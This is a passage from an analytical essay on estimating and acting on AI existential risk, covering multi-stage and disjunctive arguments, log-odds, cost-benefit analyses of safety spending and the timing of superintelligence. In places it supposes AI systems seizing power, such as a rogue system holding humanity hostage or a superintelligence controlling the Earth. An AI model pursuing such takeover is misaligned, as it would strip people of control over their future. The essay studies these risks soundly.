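Bentham's Bulldog knows about the fallacy and says he avoids it by conditioning on the earlier failures. Harms replies that saying so isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog appeals to general uncertainty about each step, but someone imagining a world where training has failed, better methods have failed and nobody has stopped the project should have learned a good deal about that world. Harms also names routes that the five steps leave out. One rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if most systems were safe, or people might gradually give up control to keep up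 with competitors.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept part of each side's case. They hold that every step towards extinction needs its own argument, because evidence for one step isn't evidence for the rest. But they reject multiplying a single series of probabilities to cover all AI risk, since misuse, accidents and gradual loss of control have different causes. They say that we can't infer much about the total risk from blocking one route until someone has looked at the others.

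### How a list can raise a probability

Lists can also lead people to overestimate a probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, points out that anyone who names many ways for something to happen, and slightly overestimates the chance of each, will conclude that it is very likely. If there are six ways to fail and each has a 50% chance of occurring when the others haven't, the chance of failure is 63/64, or 98%. The post adds that people seldom do this calculation and instead just call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that many routes lead to doom, and leave the listener to imagine a high number.

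Hardly anyone can feel the difference between a 99% and a 99.9% chance, but it can greatly change an estimate of risk over many years. Harms, who thinks the danger from superintelligence is severe, gives an example. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 says a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. If they say the same of every year, the risk over the century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If they say 99.9% instead, the risk is under 10%.

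Survival can also be framed as a chain of conditions that must all hold. In Soares's example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He doesn't endorse any numbers, but says that a cautious person might choose 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that humanity might well survive even if some of these conditions fail. If it had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one failed, and were certain to survive when all three held, its overall chance would be about 46%.

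Soares argues that a forecaster should write out both chains and make them agree. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland similarly thinks Carlsmith should ask how humanity might reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid one, because this makes it more obvious how much has to go right. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which is "an awful lot of confidence".

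Estimating the probability of survival through a chain of steps, as well as the probability of catastrophe, is useful, and neither result is a more neutral starting point than the other. If someone's chain for catastrophe gives 5% and their chain for survival gives 22.5%, they have accounted for only 27.5% of the probability. They have to work out where the other 72.5% belongs before they can trust either figure.

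### When the case for doom might be flawed

The formula for argument failure applies to high estimates as well as low ones. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe if it is sound, a person is 80% confident that it is sound, and they would otherwise put the risk at 10%. Then:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.792 + 0.02 ≈ 81%

The probability of catastrophe falls by less than a fifth, from 99% to 81%, but the probability of survival rises from 1% to 19%. Even with an argument that puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9%, the person would have to be about 99% sure that the argument was sound to stay at 99% overall. Few people can claim to be that sure of an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

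The result depends on the 10%, the risk the person would assign without the argument. Yudkowsky would choose a higher figure. He says that when engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes sooner rather than flying further than planned on half the fuel. Replacing the 10% with 90% raises the total to 97%.

The comparison with rockets works for mistakes in a plan for making AI safe, because a plan needs many things to go right, but it works less well for mistakes in the argument that AI is dangerous. Carlsmith gives some weight to the possibility that thinking of AI systems as rational agents pursuing goals is confused, and an error of that kind could easily mean the danger is smaller.

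Low estimates also need to be adjusted for possible mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone who puts the risk at 1% but then admits a 2% chance that the right figure is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero. Their estimate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.5%. He points out that Carl Shulman puts the risk at 20%, and that Scott Alexander and Lifland put it at about a third. Allowing for mistakes therefore moves very high and very low estimates towards the middle, but 81% and 1.5% are still far apart.

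### What near-certainty changes

Bentham's Bulldog estimates the risk at 2.6%, which he calls insane and compares to putting everyone in a car driven by a ten-year-old. He wants the world to do much more about the danger, a conclusion that doesn't require a probability near 1.

A very high estimate affects how much people should be willing to give up. Suppose that a treaty would cut the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 90% to 80%. If building it has a 95% chance of killing everyone, the treaty cuts the risk of extinction by 9.5 percentage points and saves an expected 760 million of the eight billion people now alive. If building it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the treaty saves an expected 40 million. Both figures are enormous, but only the first would clearly justify giving up most of what advanced AI might do for medicine and prosperity.

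Bentham's Bulldog worries that near-certainty makes people think only a ban is worth trying. Harms, who works on alignment research himself, says a ban is meant to give that research time to catch up. He also objects to people who say the overall risk is low because humanity might stop development. In his view, a single overall number mixes up what will happen if developers continue with whether they will continue.

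Yudkowsky dislikes the single number for a similar reason. In a thread quoted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that people swap their probabilities of doom at parties as they once swapped guesses about when advanced AI would arrive. He would rather they say what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Asking about policy is a better way to find out what someone believes, but a government that hears the answer still needs some idea of the risk to decide whether the policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

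If doom is nearly certain unless people act, there may be a lot to gain by acting. But if it is nearly certain whatever they do, each person's chance of making a difference is tiny, and the charge of Pascal's mugging applies again. Thorstad has argued that high risk can also make averting any one catastrophe less valuable.

### Odds and log-odds

People who think survival is very unlikely sometimes measure progress in odds. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of doom, so a 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

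| Change in the chance of doom | Odds of survival before | Odds of survival after | Gain in bits | Expected lives saved, of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 98 | 1.01 | 80 million |
| 50% to 49% | 50 to 50 | 51 to 49 | 0.06 | 80 million |

Both changes cut the risk by one percentage point, so they have the same expected value. But the first doubles humanity's chance of survival while the second barely raises it, and measured in bits the first is about 18 times as large. A funder who compared causes by bits would therefore spend far too much on the one where survival is least likely.

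Bits may still be a good measure of how hard something is to achieve. If the same amount of work doubles the odds wherever they start, it raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points, but raises a 1% chance to only about 2%. On that assumption, effort does the most good when success is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and partly burned himself out doing so.

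In a post dated 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote, without saying clearly whether he was joking, that humanity would almost certainly not solve the problem in time. He suggested that people aim to help it "die with dignity", and defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubled a tiny chance of survival would add one bit, so people could still see themselves as achieving something. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds, but calls the slogan depressing and unlikely to help anyone do so.

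Log-odds and probability always rank sure improvements from the same starting point in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One plan would certainly raise it to 2%. Another has an even chance of raising it to 10% or cutting it to 0.01%. The gamble gives about a 5% chance of survival, so it has the higher expected value. But it loses an average of 1.6 bits of log-odds, while the safe plan gains about one.

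### Desperate measures

A person who expects everyone to die may decide they have nothing left to lose. Yudkowsky's post argues at length against this reasoning. One of his imagined readers has a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, and wants to act as though it will work because otherwise everyone is dead anyway.

Yudkowsky answers that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption, but make another each time they meet an unwelcome fact. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being real. He also thinks schemes of this kind usually do harm, if only by taking people and money from better work. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept working on the problem as it really was, and so were ready when something unexpectedly went right.

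Another imagined reader proposes lying to the public about how much hope there is, to raise money and prevent panic. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer work together. Some people, like Askell's man with the purse, would count what the poor gain from a bank robbery but forget the damage to trust. Yudkowsky advises them to stop calculating and follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

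His reasons are nearly all about consequences, so he isn't objecting to expected value as a standard. He adds that he wouldn't break his principles for a plan that won't work anyway: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." That leaves open what he would do if he thought a plan would work.

The possibility of a flawed argument gives a further reason for restraint. Take the person who is 80% confident in the case for doom. If it is sound, survival has a 1% chance, and if it isn't, survival has a 90% chance. Suppose that a large deception would double the 1% to 2%, but would halve the 90% to 45% by wrecking the trust that people need to manage a difficult but survivable situation. The change in the chance of survival is:

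0.8 × (+1 point) + 0.2 × (−45 points) = −8.2 points

Someone who considers only the case in which humanity is nearly doomed will see a gain of one point and go ahead.

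## Decisions for which calculation is thought indispensable

Yudkowsky won't multiply a tiny probability by a vast payoff to show that a danger deserves attention, but he makes an exception when two projects need the same money. He says people then have to estimate how much a little more effort on each project would raise the probability of an acceptable outcome, by which he means a happy civilisation spread across the galaxies.

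### Comparing projects

Suppose one project would cut the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a million for $2 million, and another would cut it by 10 in a million for $10 million. The second removes more risk, but the first removes 50% more per dollar, so a funder with $10 million should look for five projects like the first. As with maxipok, the size of the future population doesn't affect the comparison.

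Someone who judges both projects "very promising" will miss this difference, and might miss a tenfold one. People also tend to judge an organisation by its record, but a funder needs to know what it would do with more money. An organisation might have cut the risk by 20 in a million with its first $5 million but cut it by only 2 in a million with the next $5 million, because it has already hired the best people it could find.

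Projects also differ in how long their effects last, which Muñoz Morán calls persistence in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A law restricting AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. In his example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for the next century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. He counts only the next 10,000 years and values each year equally, so humanity can expect about 5,117 more years. Halving the risk for five years adds about 29 years, or 0.56%, to that expectation, while halving it for one year adds fewer than six.

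### What a government should pay

A funder can use a ranking to decide which project to pay for first, but not when to stop. If future lives count in full, there is almost no stopping point. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* shows that, under Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, spending the entire annual output of the United States to cut existential risk by 0.0000000000005% would be as cost-effective as buying malaria nets.

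Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that no democracy would keep such a policy, which could mean cutting pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk. They also object to a halfway version, in which an analyst counts future lives and values each at the price governments use for people alive today. Their example is Jason Matheny's 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, an early attempt to estimate the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence. Under this method, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth $70 billion if there were 10¹⁶ future lives, each valued at $7 million.

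Shulman and Thornley use the standard "value of a statistical life" and don't count distant generations. US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. If workers will each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $700, then 10,000 of them accept one expected death for a total of $7 million.

They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then runs as follows:

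- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if benefits to everyone else are not counted.

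Most of these inputs are deliberately conservative. With the US Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and the paper's best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

The size of the risk reduction is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percentage points. On the harsh assumptions, counting only living Americans, the package breaks even at 0.077 points, so it fails if the true reduction is a quarter smaller than they assume. On their preferred assumptions, it breaks even at about 0.025 points.

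The total also does not show how they divide the money. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and only $10 billion is for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimates. A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail on their own.

The pandemic measures can also be defended without estimating the risk of an unprecedented disaster. COVID cost the United States around $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. There is no comparable historical record for checking the AI spending.

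Shulman and Thornley believe that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. The main exception is refuges to help civilisation recover, which do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them.

### A share of national income for AI safety

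In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the size of the risk rather than a list of measures. He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

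How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The life that an average person would still have ahead of them is worth about 120 years of income. The removable part of the risk is therefore worth:

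0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP

The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even if future generations are given no weight. If the risk is only 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The average isn't a recommended budget, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which run resembles the real world.

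Jones gives an approximate test for when to spend nothing. Multiply the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate by the number of years available and by the value of removing it. In the main case:

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

The first dollar therefore buys about $3 worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth, and the best budget would be zero.

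The disagreement between forecasters therefore makes a large difference to how much spending is justified. The 2022 tournament's medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, or about 0.4% and 0.05% a decade if the risk is spread evenly over the eight decades to 2100. With Jones's other inputs unchanged, the justified spending is about 5% of GDP a year at the experts' figure and zero at the superforecasters'.

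Jones's average share of 8.1% is over $2 trillion a year for the United States, about 2,000 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. They estimated the cost of existing proposals, whereas Jones assumes that extra money always reduces the risk further, though by gradually less as spending grows. There is no evidence that AI safety research could make good use of trillions of dollars. If the risk is near 1%, Jones's result is a good reason to think that current spending is too low, but it doesn't reliably show how much to spend.

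### Growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger people should accept for AI's potential benefits. Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. They can stop using it whenever they like and keep the income they have gained.

A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth exceeds the annual risk multiplied by this ratio:

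- At a 1% risk, the cost is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should run it.
- At a 2% risk, the cost is 2% × 6 = 12%, which is more than 10%, so they should switch it off at once.

The ratio rises as people get richer, because life becomes more valuable to them. At a 1% risk, they should stop when it reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on how much they enjoy extra income. If each doubling of income is equally good, they should run the AI for 40 years, during which incomes rise 55-fold and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies. If the benefit of extra income falls off faster and has an upper limit, a standard assumption in economics, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

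Hardly anyone could reach these answers by judgement. Risks of 1% and 2% a year both sound small, yet a 1% risk can justify 40 years of use and a 2% risk none. Jones says that the two figures are made up, so a government can't use the model to decide what to do. The model does show which disagreements matter, including one unrelated to AI, about how much people gain from becoming very rich.

The cautious answer changes if AI also helps people live longer. Large risks can then be worth accepting, even if the benefit of income has an upper limit. Extra income is worth less and less to someone who is already rich, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away.

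A mistake in such a model can also change the advice. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended Jones's work to cover pauses in AI development. According to a correction in August 2025, the code behind its table of pauses had found local rather than global optima, and the corrected code shows that some pauses are worthwhile. People could find this error because the reasoning was written down.

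### When to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes longer life the main consideration. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

Suppose that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that after a successful launch they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

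(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit drops to 33%. The limit also drops if people care less about distant years. With a discount rate of 3% a year and constant death rates, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit falls to 44%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

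The best delay depends heavily on whose survival counts. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, if the launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, delaying it another year helps existing people only if the delay cuts that chance by more than about 2.2 percentage points.

By contrast, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AGI against other threats to humanity as a whole. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, waiting is worthwhile as long as it cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points a year. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily launching at a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

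In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only existing people, although he made the 10¹⁶ lives that might follow them famous. In a preface to the forum version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that anyone who wants the best timeline overall must consider other factors too. A commenter who defends the paper says they wouldn't endorse its narrow focus on existing people all things considered.

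In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people do. His objection is fair if policymakers remember the 97% and forget the restriction to existing people. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an input, such as the 1,400 years or the decision to ignore future generations, and the arithmetic makes that input easy to identify.

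### Setting a numerical limit

A regulator who wants to allow AI systems below a certain level of risk has to choose a number for that level. Price's aviation standard is one candidate, and cost-benefit analysis gives another. If extinction would kill 330 million Americans and each life is worth $10 million, the loss is $3.3 quadrillion. An AI system that brings Americans $1 trillion of benefits would then justify an extinction risk of at most 1 in 3,300.

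| Reasoning | Chance of extinction it would allow |
|---|---|
| Match commercial aviation (Price) | 1 in 10 million |
| Cost-benefit test for $1 trillion of benefits | 1 in 3,300 |
| Faster growth, with an upper limit on the benefit of income (Jones) | 4% |
| Faster growth, with each doubling of income equally good (Jones) | 33% |
| Life expectancy of 60 years instead of 40 (Bostrom) | 33% |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years instead of 40 (Bostrom) | 97% |

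The highest limit is almost ten million times the lowest. Price's standard leaves out what AI might be worth, and Bostrom's figures exclude anyone not yet born. So people can't choose a limit without deciding which benefits count and for whom.

A limit is also useless if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports still describe the risk as "very low" or "low", and METR agreed with "low" in October without giving a number. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 3,300 couldn't tell from these assessments whether the company's models were within it. Physicists could point to cosmic rays to show that the risk from a collider was below some figure, but AI developers have no comparable evidence. A government that required proof that the risk was below one in ten million would in effect be banning the technology, which some people would welcome, though they should argue for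 a ban openly.

### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

Calculation can also expose an assumption that an argument in words leaves out. Many people reason that because existential risk is high and the future could be vast, reducing the risk must be overwhelmingly important. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that a high level of risk can undermine this conclusion.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the chance of extinction is r in every century. If humanity gets through the present century, it gains v for this century, has a 1 − r chance of gaining v for the next, and so on. The total is:

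v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. The action is ten times as likely to save humanity when the risk is 20%, but humanity then lasts only a tenth as long on average. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

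Thorstad tries two more generous assumptions, and neither gives an astronomical result. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time that has passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 4.5v. If instead an action cuts the risk by 10% in this century and every future one, it is worth five-ninths of v.

The result changes completely under the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk falls to l per century after this one, surviving the present century is worth v/l instead of v/r, and the gain becomes:

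f × r × v/l = frv/l

With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the gain is still 0.1v if l is 0.2. If l is 0.0001, the gain is 200v, which is 2,000 times as much for the same action.

The dangerous period also has to be short. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in multiples of v, if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes. The first column uses the formula above, and the rest are Thorstad's figures.

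| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend a great deal on surviving until then. The other has to get through a whole year, so they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

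The hypothesis greatly affects the comparison with malaria nets. If the risk stays at 20% per century and the population stays at eight billion, surviving this century secures five centuries, or four trillion years of life. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI safety spending, which cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, then saves 40 million years of life at $25 each. A net programme that saves a life for $4,000, adding 60 years, costs about $67 per year of life. AI safety is still more cost-effective, but by a factor of less than three, compared with 40 trillion on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

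### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a sharp fall in risk, one of which is that humanity will become wiser and more united. A country with 5% of the world's population would already suffer a twentieth of the deaths in an extinction, so a united world would have only twenty times as much reason as that country to prevent it. A factor of twenty is far short of the 2,000-fold drop in risk that turns 0.1v into 200v.

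An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner provides another reason. In the model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it.

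Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, out of a total existential risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad sees no reason why a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

He sets aside what may be the most important possibility, that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. Bostrom suggests in his new paper that a well-behaved superintelligence might do this by helping to prevent wars and defend against engineered diseases. Someone who expects this has a reason to believe that risk is high now and will be low later. They also have to believe that the AI, or whoever controls it, would keep the world safe for thousands of centuries.

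Chappell replies to Thorstad that even a small credence in the hypothesis can be enough, and this reply also applies to this model. With a 1% credence that l is 0.0001 and a 99% credence that it stays at 0.2, the expected gain is about 2.1v, roughly twenty times the gain without the hypothesis.

Muñoz Morán tested how the hypothesis combines with growth in the value of the future. He compared the value of cutting the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size for five years in twenty scenarios. He measured that value in units of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

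| | Every year is equally valuable | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stays constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 55,000 |

Value might grow with the cube of time if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. The time of perils multiplies the gain by about 18 if the value of a year is constant and by about 160,000 if it grows cubically. (Muñoz Morán writes that cubic growth makes the action 11 million times as valuable in a time of perils, but his figures imply about six million.) A second dangerous period later would remove only about a fifth of the gain.

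Even the smallest figure in the table is substantial. One year of the world in 2023 is worth about 6.8 billion years of healthy life, so 0.0005 of it is 3.4 million. If the action cost $100 million, each year of healthy life would cost about $30. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. His result therefore does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's case, which doesn't depend on a long future.

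The low risk that these models assume after the time of perils may also be too high. A steady risk of 0.01% a year gives humanity less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of lasting another million years. A civilisation that had already survived for a million years might reasonably expect its annual risk to be much lower.

Two people who honestly have no idea how dangerous later centuries will be can still calculate very different expected gains, because each has to choose how to represent that ignorance. Suppose that r is 0.2, f is 0.1, and l could be anything from one in a million to 20% per century. If the first person treats every value in that range as equally likely, nearly all the probability falls on values above 0.1%, and the expected gain is about 1.2v. If the second treats every power of ten as equally likely, very low values get much more weight, and the expected gain is about 1,600v.
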